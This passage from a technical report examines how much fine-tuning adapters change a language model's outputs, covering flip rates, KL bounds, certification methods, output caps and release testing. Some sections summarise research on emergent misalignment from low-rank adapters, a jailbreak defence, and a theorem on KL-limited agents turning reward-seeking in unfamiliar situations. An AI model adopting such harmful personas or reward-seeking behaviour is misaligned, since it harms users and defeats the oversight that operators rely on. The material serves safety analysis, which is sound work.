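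The perturbation was tiny where the adapter added it, but it changed the output distribution considerably, with a mean KL divergence of 0.088 nats. Hou and Wang describe this drift as small. For comparison, if a model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% and the adapter makes them equal, the divergence is 0.082 nats. On one medical question in twenty, the measured divergence was at least 0.406 nats.

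The position of the active tokens may also matter. Hou and Wang ended every medical prompt with the same instruction to choose among A, B, C and D, and every news prompt with an instruction to choose a category. If the two kinds of prompt share any wording or formatting near the end, the adapter could be active just before the answer.

The fixed scale of 0.2 and short mem vectors must account for most of the ratio's smallness, although the paper calls the gate the primary defence against unwanted perturbations. On active tokens in the medical test, the gate averaged 0.64, and fixing it at 1 raised the mean ratio only from 0.275% to 0.505%, a factor of about 1.8. Removing the part of the gate that compares mem with the hidden state made almost no difference, leaving the ratio at 0.273%.

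The n-gram matches would be more useful for switching the adapter on or off for a whole prompt. Hou and Wang calculated the share of active tokens in each prompt and set a threshold that 95% of unseen news prompts passed. Only 0.60% of the medical prompts passed it. A server that turned the news adapter off below this threshold would leave at least 99.4% of the medical answers exactly as the base model gives them, but it would also turn the adapter off for about 5% of news prompts. Hou and Wang used the threshold only to compare ways of recognising a domain and did not run the adapter with this switch. Benchmark prompts also have fixed wording, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than real requests.

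### Why the idealised bound fails

Hou and Wang also derive a limit on what the adapter should add outside its domain. Let ρ be the share of table rows in use after training. If the four hash functions are independent and spread n-grams evenly, an n-gram that never occurred in training finds all four of its rows in use with probability at most ρ⁴. Adding up the lengths of the added vectors over the four layers then gives an expected total per token of at most

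4 · 0.2 · 3 · ρ⁴ · L

where 4 is the number of layers, 0.2 the scale, 3 the number of kinds of n-gram, and L the greatest length of mem after a false match. With ρ at 0.222, the limit is about 0.0058 L.

The same assumptions imply that at most 0.73% of tokens (3ρ⁴) should be active, but the measured share was more than 35 times as high. This is partly because the derivation covers only n-grams absent from the training texts, and unrelated texts share n-grams. For example, a medical question and a news article may both contain "one of the".

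Hou and Wang also acknowledge that the hash functions are not independent, which they attribute to shared input tokens and the uneven frequencies of natural language. The printed formula suggests a simpler cause. All four functions compute the same weighted sum of the token numbers, then each adds a different constant and takes the remainder after division by 90,007. For example, if there were only ten rows, two n-grams with sums of 14 and 24 would both get row 4 with a constant of 0, and row 7 with a constant of 3. Any two n-grams that collide in one table therefore collide in all four, so the other three tables never reject a false match that the first one accepts. If the software follows the printed formula, the chance of a false match is about 22% for each kind of n-gram instead of 0.24%. Giving the functions different multipliers should bring the chance closer to the intended value.

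Even if its assumptions held, the formula would limit only the average size of what the adapter adds, not the number of answers that change.

### How the margin determines whether an answer changes

Suppose the base model gives its leading answer the score z₁ and a rival the score z₂, so the margin is m = z₁ − z₂. The adapter changes these scores by δ₁ and δ₂. The rival overtakes the leader if

δ₂ − δ₁ > m

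In other words, the rival's score must gain more on the leader's than the margin. If there are several rivals, each has its own margin and needs its own check. Four questions show how this works:

| Question | Margin | Change in leader's score | Change in rival's score | Rival's gain | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | −0.30 | +0.50 | 0.80 | No |
| B | 0.50 | +0.60 | +0.90 | 0.30 | No |
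| C | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0.15 | Yes |
| D | 0.05 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | No |

The adapter changes the scores least on question C, yet that is the only question where it changes the answer. On question A, the runner-up answer gains over five times as much as on C, but not enough to close a wide margin. Question D has the narrowest margin, but its answer stays the same because the adapter happens to shift the scores toward the answer already ahead.

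The number of changed answers therefore depends on how many questions have narrow margins. Suppose 10% of the questions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the rest have wider ones. If the rival gains 0.5 on every question, 10% of all answers change, and if it gains 0.05, 1% change. A perturbation ten times smaller thus changes a tenth as many answers, but some will still change unless it is smaller than the narrowest margin in the test. These margins come from the base model alone, so an operator can find out how many questions have narrow margins before training any adapter.

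Rounding errors also perturb the hidden state slightly, and they provide direct evidence for this argument. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares outputs in two 16-bit number formats on 100 school mathematics problems per model. In one comparison, the hidden-state error had an average length of 0.999 where the outputs diverged and 1.052 where they agreed. The part of the error that acted on the margin between the top two scores was also about the same in both groups, but the margin itself differed by a factor of more than 100.

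The margin argument also helps explain why total variation predicts changed answers well. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so moving 0.04 of probability from one answer to another gives a total variation of 0.04. In a simple example, each question has two possible answers, the leading answer's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across questions, and the adapter raises or lowers it by 0.04 equally often. The leading answer's probability starts below 0.54 in 8% of questions. The adapter lowers it in half of these, so 4% of answers change, matching the total variation of 0.04.

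Real questions need not follow this pattern, but compressed models seem to come close to it. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Almeida Felicio found that the share of changed answers was close to the mean total variation in 19 language models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same study covered 802 compressed or perturbed copies of those models. An operator would have to check whether the relation also holds for adapters.

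### How flips cancel out

The adapted model's accuracy equals the base model's accuracy plus the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. Accuracy can therefore stay the same however many predictions flip, as long as the two rates are equal. They were almost equal in the medical test, and the same thing happens when engineers compress models.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six schemes for quantising Llama 2 and Yi chat models on seven benchmarks. Quantisation compresses a model by storing or processing its numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy usually moved by no more than two percentage points, but with most schemes several percent of the answers flipped between right and wrong, and in one case 13.6% did. The following results are for MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in many subjects. The last column also includes changes from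 one wrong answer to another.

| Model and compression | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Flips | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 8-bit (LLM.int8) | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% | 5.20% |
| Llama-2-13B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | 53.54% | −0.14 | 6.49% | 10.01% |
| Llama-2-70B, 4-bit (Bitsandbytes) | 63.17% | −0.78 | 5.65% | 8.08% |
| Llama-2-70B, 8-bit (GPTQ) | 63.17% | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.39% |

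The last row shows that compression does not always cause many flips. That scheme compressed only the weights, to eight bits each, and its flip rate on MMLU was at most 1.4% in all five models.

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly balance, even though a right answer has three wrong options to flip to and a wrong answer has only one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by margins, which they measure as differences in probability. Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.758 when its answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers are easier to change. With 4-bit Bitsandbytes compression, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. Out of 10,000 questions, that is about 320 of the 6,317 right answers and 490 of the 3,683 wrong ones. Roughly half of those 490 changed to the right option, because a wrong answer's closest rival is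 often the right one, so the model loses about 320 right answers and gains about 240.

The news adapter had a similar effect on medical questions. It made 7.1% of the base model's right answers wrong and corrected 8.1% of its wrong ones. The base model had somewhat more right answers than wrong ones, so the numbers of answers changed in each direction were almost equal.

The comparison with compression also casts doubt on the figure of 7.55%. Hou and Wang define a changed prediction as any difference in the top answer, which should include changes from one wrong answer to another. But the negative and positive flips alone add up to exactly 7.55%. The base model got about 1,940 medical questions wrong, and it is hard to believe that none of those answers changed to another wrong option, so the reported rate probably counts only flips. For Llama-2-13B, which started from almost the same accuracy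 on MMLU, wrong-to-wrong changes raised the total by about half. If the same were true here, the news adapter would have changed nearly 12% of the medical answers.

Flips sometimes correct many more answers than they spoil. On the news test, the medical adapter corrected about 136 and spoiled about 27. This may be because both tasks ask the model to choose from a short list, so practice on one could help with the other. Hou and Wang give a similar explanation for a LoRA that learned from news and improved on medical questions.

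Averages over several tasks can also hide changes. In the legal test, the Engram Adapter moved the overall average by only 0.62 points, but the score for identifying the function of a passage in a court decision rose by 4.9 points and the score for recognising unfair terms of service fell by 4.7.

Later studies of compression found the same pattern with other measures. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that, as the number of bits fell, agreement on individual questions declined before accuracy dropped much. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), 13–14% of responses flipped on two bias tests and 21% on a third, even where overall bias scores did not change significantly.

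Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting KL divergence or the flip rate alongside accuracy. These two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981. However, *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that KL divergence is sensitive to near-zero probabilities, which are common in heavily compressed models. An option the model is very unlikely to choose can therefore affect the measure.

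If an operator has promised to leave the base model's behaviour alone, a corrected answer does not make up for one that becomes wrong, because different users may depend on the two answers. Some users may therefore be worse off even when accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning.

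Longer outputs leave more room for change. On GSM8K, 8-bit compression lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-70B by 0.3 points but flipped 14.3% of its answers. *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of shortcuts in serving software, found that when models had to write out a response, output length was as good a predictor of changed answers as the margin.

### Small norm, small rank and few parameters

Engineers may call an adapter small because of its norm, its rank or the number of parameters they train. Each claim limits something different:

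| Claim | What it limits | What can still be large |
|---|---|---|
| Small norm | The length of the added vector, for inputs of a given length | The number of changed answers |
| Small rank | The number of independent directions in which one matrix's output can change | The distance moved in those directions |
| Few trained parameters | The variety of updates that training can produce | The norm, the rank and the number of matrices that change |

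For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, an update of 0.001 times the identity matrix has rank 4,096 and spectral norm 0.001, and a single number determines it. A rank-one LoRA on the same matrix has 8,192 trained numbers, and its norm can be far larger, as shown earlier.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the number of parameters close to its minimum. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the strongest singular directions of each base matrix W and uses the update

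UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

Here U and V hold those directions, Σ holds their singular values, and the matrices P₁ to Pₙ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many weight matrices can share. With full sharing, changing one number alters every adapted matrix.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, to raise the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers (26 bytes). Training the same number of parameters on written solutions reached only 83%. The GSM8K gain may be smaller, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, which would leave an improvement of only 3.6 points. On the harder MATH-500 test, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%. Such tiny updates may work mainly by strengthening abilities the base model already has, an effect of reinforcement learning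 that Morris and colleagues cite from earlier research.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested similar adapters on ten models from four families. They replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries values for the trained numbers and uses the scores to choose which values to try next. With up to four trained numbers, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning. They also point out that an ordinary rank-one LoRA on a model of this size still trains millions of parameters, because each adapted matrix needs its own A and B.

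These mathematics adapters had the effects their makers intended. Work on emergent misalignment concerns broad changes towards behaviour that was not in the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original 2025 experiments, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The models also began giving harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, did not have this effect.

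Even a rank-one adapter can produce such a change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single rank-one LoRA for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and tested the model on eight harmless questions, with 50 responses to each. The share of harmful responses rose sharply early in training. The adapter had a scaling factor of 256, so its low rank did not imply a small norm. Rao and colleagues warn that the phenomenon is sensitive to superficial features of the data. Brief training on safe advice seemed to protect the model from a second round of training on risky advice, but this protection largely disappeared when the safe and risky answers were of similar length.

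Lower rank may even broaden an adapter's effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. With low-rank LoRAs, 3.4% of responses to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 0.3% after full retraining on the same data. They suggest that an update with little capacity lowers its training loss most easily by strengthening a general harmful persona already in the base model, while full retraining has enough capacity to learn the coding flaws separately. They attribute the difference to the update's structure rather than its norm.

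The pattern depends on the training data, since full retraining on bad medical advice made more than 20% of responses harmful. The results come from one model family, and some come from a single training run. Even so, they are a reason not to rely on low rank to confine an adapter's influence to its task.

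## Proving a bound on the outputs

Counting changed answers on a test set shows how often an adapter moves the scores by more than the margin on similar inputs. To rule this out on untested inputs, an engineer needs a proved limit on how far the scores can move. The engineer can derive that limit by analysing the layers after the adapter, or the server can enforce it by altering the scores.

### The margin certificate

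Suppose an adapter adds a vector d of length at most e to the activation h. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the later layers from the activation to each logit, on a stated set that contains both h and h + d. For every logit zᵢ,

|zᵢ(h + d) − zᵢ(h)| ≤ L‖d‖ ≤ Le

The leading logit can fall by at most Le and any other logit can rise by at most Le, so the margin between them can shrink by at most 2Le. If the margin exceeds 2Le, the top prediction stays the same. With e = 0.08 and L = 5, each logit moves by at most 0.4, so the adapter cannot change any top prediction with a margin above 0.8.

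The inequality works in both directions, so the margin can come from either model. An operator who sees a margin of 0.9 in the adapted model's output knows, without running the base model, that it would have chosen the same token. If this holds at every token of a reply, and both models always pick the highest-scoring token, the base model would have written the same reply.

The length e must cover everything the adapter adds at every token, because attention can carry a change at an early token to the last one. If an adapter adds a vector of length 0.08 at each of 1,000 tokens, the combined vector has length 0.08 × √1000, or about 2.5. If L for the combined vector is still 5, the margin must exceed about 25.

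If the adapter acts in several layers, the engineer can imagine switching on its sites one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Each step adds one perturbation, which then passes only through base-model layers. The total change in a logit is therefore at most L₁e₁ + L₂e₂ + …, with one term for each site.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

Finding L is the hard part. The simplest method is to multiply the constants of the layers. A transformer layer returns h + f(h), so if f has a constant of 1, the layer's constant can be as high as 2. Over 30 such layers the product is 2³⁰, about a billion. With e = 0.08, the margin would have to exceed 170 million, so the bound is useless for real predictions. Even with a constant of 1.2 per layer, the product is 237 and the required margin is about 38.

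The product is so large because it assumes that each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

The bottleneck that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that real networks are far from the worst case. But they measured it at particular inputs, so their measurement does not bound what happens at others.

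### Why attention and normalisation are hard to bound

The softmax inside attention is less of an obstacle than it looks. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that if no difference between two attention scores changes by more than 0.2, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most 0.1, however many tokens there are.

Attention scores make the bound difficult to prove because each is the product of a query and a key. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, so the effect of changing a query grows with the length of the key, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds for vectors of every length.

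Ataei also proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query and a key can both vary and each entry has its own interval. No known algorithm solves every such case in a time that stays manageable as the vectors get longer. With a fixed query, computing the exact worst case takes a median of 0.13 seconds per head on GPT-2 small, but an adapter usually changes the query too. A norm limit confines the perturbation to a ball instead of separate intervals, and Ataei leaves open how hard that case is in general.

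Normalisation limits the length of the vectors that attention receives, which makes a finite constant possible. But normalisation also has its own constant, because dividing a vector by its root mean square can multiply a small perturbation by the reciprocal of that root mean square. For a residual vector of width 4,096, this factor is 0.64 if the vector has length 100 and 64 if it has length 1. The software usually adds a small number such as 0.00001 under the square root, which keeps the factor below about 316. A proof that cannot rule out very short vectors has to use this upper limit of 316 at every normalisation.

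Layer normalisation stops the bounds from growing without limit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that no entry of a layer-normalised vector of width d can exceed √(d − 1) in magnitude before the learned weights and biases are applied. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the limit is 27.7 at any depth and for any perturbation. But the entries have a root mean square of about 1, so an interval from −27.7 to 27.7 excludes almost none of the values that could occur.

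### Bound propagation

Verifiers usually compute a limit that is valid but higher than the true worst case. Interval bound propagation, for example, calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then 3x lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The method does not track that both terms in 3x − 3x depend on the same x, so it gives the difference a range from −0.6 to 0.6, although the result is always zero.

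Linear bound propagation keeps part of this connection. For each nonlinear operation, a method such as CROWN finds one straight line that stays above the curve and another that stays below it, over the range of possible inputs to that operation. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with its lines, until it has a linear formula in the original perturbation, whose maximum is easy to calculate. A variant called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to get a tighter upper bound.

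The result is still loose because the method bounds each operation separately. Suppose a perturbation has length at most 1, and the network adds up the squares of its 768 entries. The sum cannot exceed 1, but any single square could equal 1, so a method that bounds each square separately gives a bound of 768. Almost the same thing happens when layer normalisation calculates a variance. Ataei puts the overestimate of this second-order term at a factor of 767 for GPT-2 small, and proves that no choice of slopes can remove such an excess in a single layer of operations.

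Ataei's own certificate treats a whole attention head as one problem. It uses conic programming, a form of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently, to track how the query, keys and attention weights vary together. The table compares the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short texts and perturbing every token. It shows the median overshoot, which is the gap between the bound and the highest output a search found, divided by the range over which the output can move.

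| Method | Perturbation of 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 7.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 19.2 |
| CROWN | 0.083 | 0.186 | 0.636 | 2.17 |
| α-CROWN | 0.072 | 0.159 | 0.527 | 1.72 |
| Conic certificate | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.098 |

Perturbations of this size are realistic for adapters, since the Engram Adapter's ratios on active tokens were similar. At 1%, CROWN's bound for a single head in a small 2019 model overshoots by more than twice the output's range. A bound for a full model has to pass through many such heads in succession.

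The conic certificate is much tighter, but its running time grows quickly with the length of the text. Certifying one head at one position took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens of context, 115 seconds with nine and 382 seconds with thirteen. CROWN took about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds with five tokens. Ataei certifies individual heads and leaves bounds through several layers to future work.

### Following the difference between two models

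An operator wants to know how far two models' outputs can differ on the same input, which is a narrower question than how much each output can vary across inputs. Suppose the base model computes 2x, the adapted model computes 2.01x, and x lies between −1 and 1. Bounding each model separately gives ranges of −2 to 2 and −2.01 to 2.01, which only guarantee that the outputs differ by at most 4.01. Subtracting the formulas first gives a difference of 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in size.

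The same subtraction works inside a network. If the base model feeds x into a weight matrix W and the adapted model feeds in x + v, a LoRA on that matrix makes the outputs differ by

Wv + sBA(x + v)

The large term Wx cancels, and the difference that remains has norm at most ‖W‖₂‖v‖ + ‖sBA‖₂‖x + v‖. The difference is therefore zero if the adapter adds nothing (sBA = 0) and the inputs agree (v = 0), which bounding the two models separately would not show.

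The engineer still has to bound the effect of the difference on the next attention or feed-forward part, which is nonlinear. If the proof multiplies the difference by a worst-case constant at each step, the bound still grows with depth. Subtraction therefore removes the looseness from the two models' shared computation, but not the looseness from attention and normalisation.

### Certificates around one input

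A constant for a large set of activations has to allow for the most sensitive point in the set. An engineer can often prove more by studying the neighbourhood of one input:

1. Run the base model on the input and record the margin m between the leading answer and a rival.
2. Calculate the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation. This takes into account how the layers cancel or reinforce each other at this input.
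3. Find a limit R on the remainder, which is the error made by treating the margin as a straight-line function, for every perturbation of length up to e.
4. Accept the prediction as safe if m exceeds the length of the gradient times e, plus R. Repeat the check for each rival.

With e = 0.08 again and a gradient of length 2, the first-order term is at most 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. If the gradient can change by at most 20 per unit of distance, the remainder is at most ½ × 20 × 0.08² = 0.064. The margin has to exceed 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224, compared with 0.8 under the cruder constant. Doubling e doubles the bound on the first-order term but quadruples the bound on the remainder, so this method works best for small perturbations.

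The remainder is the difficult part to bound. Ataei examined the remainders of whole GPT-2 blocks, each made up of one attention part and one feed-forward part. The theory predicted that bounding the operations separately would overestimate the largest remainder by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722). For the smaller perturbations tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times as loose as predicted.

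Zhang and colleagues applied the local approach to the whole of GPT-2 small. They allowed every entry of every token's starting vector to change by up to 0.002. In 45 of 50 cases, they certified that the model's next token would still beat the other 19 leading candidates. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify only 20 of the 50, mainly because they used a much cruder bound for the remaining tokens.

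For certificates about a model's internal workings, the gap between the cases certified and the cases where no counterexample is found widens with model size. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues certified which token received the most attention in 47.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. A search for counterexamples found none in 78.1% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases were probably stable too. In GPT-2 medium, with a perturbation half as large, they certified 41.1% of cases, and the search found no counterexample in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

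These results through several layers are not complete proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the remainder by sampling perturbations and then multiply the estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for the complete GPT-2. They tested 450 combinations of input and perturbation size and found no counterexample, which is good evidence but not proof. They also give a formula for the remainder that needs no sampling. On a four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the formula's value, so a full proof using the formula would have had to allow for a remainder at least 75 times as large.

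An operator who has the adapter and a particular request can run the model with and without the adapter and compare the answers, which is exact and takes far less computation than a local certificate. A local certificate is more useful when the adapter does not exist yet or may change, because a single calculation can cover every adapter clipped to length at most e.

### A term that keeps its length can still change the output

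All these certificates need a limit on the change from the base model's activation, and limiting the length of some term in the adapted model does not always provide one. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, by scaling what one layer adds to the residual stream at the most recent tokens. The scaling factor ω lies between −1 and 1, and it falls when attention stays more spread out than it was on the prompt.

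Multiplying the layer's addition by ω cannot lengthen it, because |ω| ≤ 1, but it changes the layer's output by |1 − ω| times the addition's original length. For example, if the residual vector is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 3), the output is (10, 3). Setting ω to −1 changes the output to (10, −3), a distance of 6, although the addition still has length 3.

The reversal has a large effect on behaviour. With the full method, Llama-3.1-8B resisted an average of 97.00% of attacks across seven kinds of jailbreak. When Dang and colleagues kept ω from going below zero, the average fell to 41.71%. An operator who rescales part of the base model therefore has to bound the displacement that the rescaling causes, not just the length of the rescaled part.

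Dang and colleagues derive a limit on the output distribution from that displacement. Let Λ be the largest factor by which the later layers can stretch a small change into a change of the whole logit vector, at any point on the straight path between the two activations. For a displacement of length e, they show that

KL ≤ ¼(Λe)²

With Λ = 5 and e = 0.08, the limit is 0.04 nats. This result is conditional, because Dang and colleagues assume that Λ exists and do not calculate it for any of their models. Calculating it would raise all the difficulties described above. The formula is still informative about small changes, since halving the displacement reduces the limit to a quarter if Λ stays the same.

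### Capping the outputs directly

A server can avoid analysing later layers by directly limiting how much the adapter changes each logit. It runs the base model and the adapted model on the same text and subtracts each base logit from the adapted one. It sets any difference above c to c and any difference below −c to −c, adds the result back to the base logit, and uses the resulting logits to pick the next token.

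This gives a certified bound for every input and every adapter. If no logit moves by more than c, each exponential in the softmax, and therefore their sum, changes by a factor of at most e^c, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Each token's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2c), up or down. If c is 0.1, the factor is 1.22, so a token with a probability of 1% ends up between 0.82% and 1.22%.

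The limit on KL divergence takes one more step. Let pᵢ be the base model's probabilities, q the capped distribution and δᵢ the change in logit i. Substituting the softmax formula gives

KL(p‖q) = log(Σ pᵢ e^(δᵢ)) − Σ pᵢ δᵢ

We replace each δᵢ with tδᵢ and let t rise from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the expression and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is the variance of the δᵢ under the probabilities at that value of t, which is at most c² because every δᵢ lies between −c and c. Integrating twice shows that the expression is at most c²/2 at t = 1. Swapping the two models only reverses the signs of the δᵢ, so the same bound applies to KL(q‖p). For c = 0.1, this bound is 0.005 nats per token.

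These small amounts accumulate over a reply. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that for a model that writes one token at a time, the KL divergence of the whole output equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.005 nats per token can total 5 nats. That is enough for the adapted model to always give a kind of reply that the base model would give only 0.67% of the time, because log(1/0.0067) is about 5.

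A typical reply would use much less of the allowance. The divergence at a step reaches 0.005 nats only if the base model's probability is split about evenly between tokens that the adapter raises and tokens that it lowers. If one token has a probability of 99%, the divergence at that step is at most about 0.0002 nats.

The limits in the table below show what an operator gives up by choosing a tight cap. The "largest margin" is the widest gap between two base logits that the adapter can close.

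| Cap c | Largest change in a probability | KL per token, at most | KL over 1,000 tokens, at most | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 times | 0.00005 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 times | 0.005 nats | 5 nats | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 0.125 nats | 125 nats | 1 |
| 2.3 | 99 times | 2.6 nats | about 2,600 nats | 4.6 |

With c at 0.1, the adapter can change the top token only where the base model's first choice is at most 1.22 times as likely as the rival token. It can settle near-ties, but it cannot teach the model an answer to which the base model gives a low probability. Raising a correct token from 1% to 50% requires a c of about 2.3, at which the KL limit barely restricts the adapter. The server also has to run both models at every token and keep a separate cache for each, which roughly doubles the work.

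One compromise is to apply the tight cap only outside the adapter's task. The guarantee then depends on correctly identifying which requests belong to the task, and the earlier experiments with gates show that such decisions are often wrong. Another option is to give each reply a fixed total allowance of KL divergence from the base model. The server calculates the divergence before each token and switches to the base model's probabilities once the next step would exceed what remains. This lets the adapter make a few large changes, but a long reply may lose the adapter's help partway through.

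### What a small KL divergence leaves open

The direction of a KL divergence affects which changes a limit on it rules out. Suppose the base model gives an outcome a probability of zero and the adapted model gives it 1%. KL(base‖adapted) is then only 0.01 nats, but KL(adapted‖base) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting KL(adapted‖base) for safety because this divergence heavily penalises putting probability on things the base model hardly ever does. They reject a limit on total variation for the same reason. The total variation in this example is 0.01, so a limit of 0.01 would allow the new outcome.

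The limit must also apply to each request. An average of 0.005 nats over 1,000 requests could come from 5 nats on one request and none on the rest, which is the pattern an adapter with a rare trigger would produce.

Even a strict limit on every reply is only as good as the base model. Cohen and colleagues study an agent trained by reinforcement learning under a KL limit that keeps it close to a base model, which has learned to imitate a trusted source, such as careful people. They first show that the agent can be close to the base model, and the base model close to the trusted source, without the agent being close to the trusted source. If the trusted source never takes some action, while the base model and the agent both take it 1% of the time, then the agent's divergence from the base model is zero and the trusted source's divergence from the base model is about 0.01 nats, but the agent's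 divergence from the trusted source is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns unfamiliar situations. The base model in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the trusted source's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each explanation, there is a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened before, and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards.
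2. Past data cannot distinguish the two, because they have agreed on everything so far.
3. The variant needs a slightly longer description. If the extra part takes Δ bits, the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behaviour at least that share of its probability once the event occurs. An agent that adopts the behaviour diverges from the imitator by about Δ bits at most, however long it continues.

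If the extra description took 100 bits, the total would be about 69 nats. An allowance of 0.005 nats per token adds up to that after about 14,000 tokens, although a cap on every token would at least stop the agent from using it all at once. More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

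This matters if near-maximal reward is itself dangerous, for example because the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want. Cohen and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who trained models on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and found that the true reward eventually fell as the models diverged further from the base model.

The theorem has limited bearing on current adapters because it proves that a high-reward policy exists within the KL limit, not that training would find it, and because it assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no existing language model is. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base model. They report that the agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours, with bad but not catastrophic results. They add that the experiment does not settle whether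 reward-seeking policies are as simple in practice as the theory assumes.

A KL limit has a practical weakness for an operator because it treats all of the base model's probabilities as equally trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, the base model may give an action a probability of 1% because there is good reason to consider the action, or because the model never learned to rule it out. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the agent cannot exploit probabilities of the second kind. They prove that this would avoid the problem in theory, but the imitator would take too much computation to run exactly, and they had no way to test an approximation.

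## Testing an adapter before release

An output cap tight enough to guarantee little change also limits how much the model can learn through the adapter. Most operators will therefore use a looser cap or none, and rely on a test to measure how much the adapter changes the model's behaviour. The test compares the adapted model with the base model on a sample of prompts. It can support a statistical bound if the operator decides what to count before seeing any results.

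### Setting the limits and choosing the prompts

The operator first writes down what must stay the same and how much change is acceptable. For a hospital's adapter, the list might look like this:

| Test set | What counts as a change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (the target task) | A right answer that becomes wrong | At most 2%, and accuracy must rise |
| Other requests from last month's traffic | Any different answer | At most 1% |
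| Safety-relevant requests | A refusal that becomes a harmful answer | At most 0.1% |

General and safety-relevant prompts need separate results. Suppose an operator pools 9,000 general prompts with 1,000 safety-relevant ones, and the adapter breaks 50 refusals but changes no other answers. The pooled rate of change is 0.5%, which looks acceptable, but 5% of the safety-relevant answers have changed.

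The mix of prompts within a set also affects the result. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested compressed versions of two models on twelve public tasks. Weighting every task equally, instead of every question, raised the compressed models' rates of changed predictions by a factor of 1.26 to 1.36. For general use, the safest choice is a random sample of real traffic, excluding anything the developer used to train or select the adapter.

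Both models then answer the same prompts, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The test should use the same software, hardware and number format the operator will use in service. If the operator plans to merge the adapter into the base weights, the test should use the merged version, because merging rounds the weights differently. The results should include the changed-prediction rate (counting changes from one wrong answer to another), the negative and positive flips, and the mean and 95th percentile of the KL divergence.

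### Measuring the noise floor

The base model may answer some prompts differently when the operator runs it twice on the same set. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. In a language model, the order depends on which requests the server processes together and which kernel, or low-level GPU routine, it uses. The share of answers that change for this reason is the noise floor, and the operator has to measure it before attributing any changes to the adapter.

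Blagojevich and Sunderland did this for two models that choose one option from a fixed list. The table gives the number of changed answers out of 2,400.

| Difference between the two runs | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit weights | 0 | 0 |
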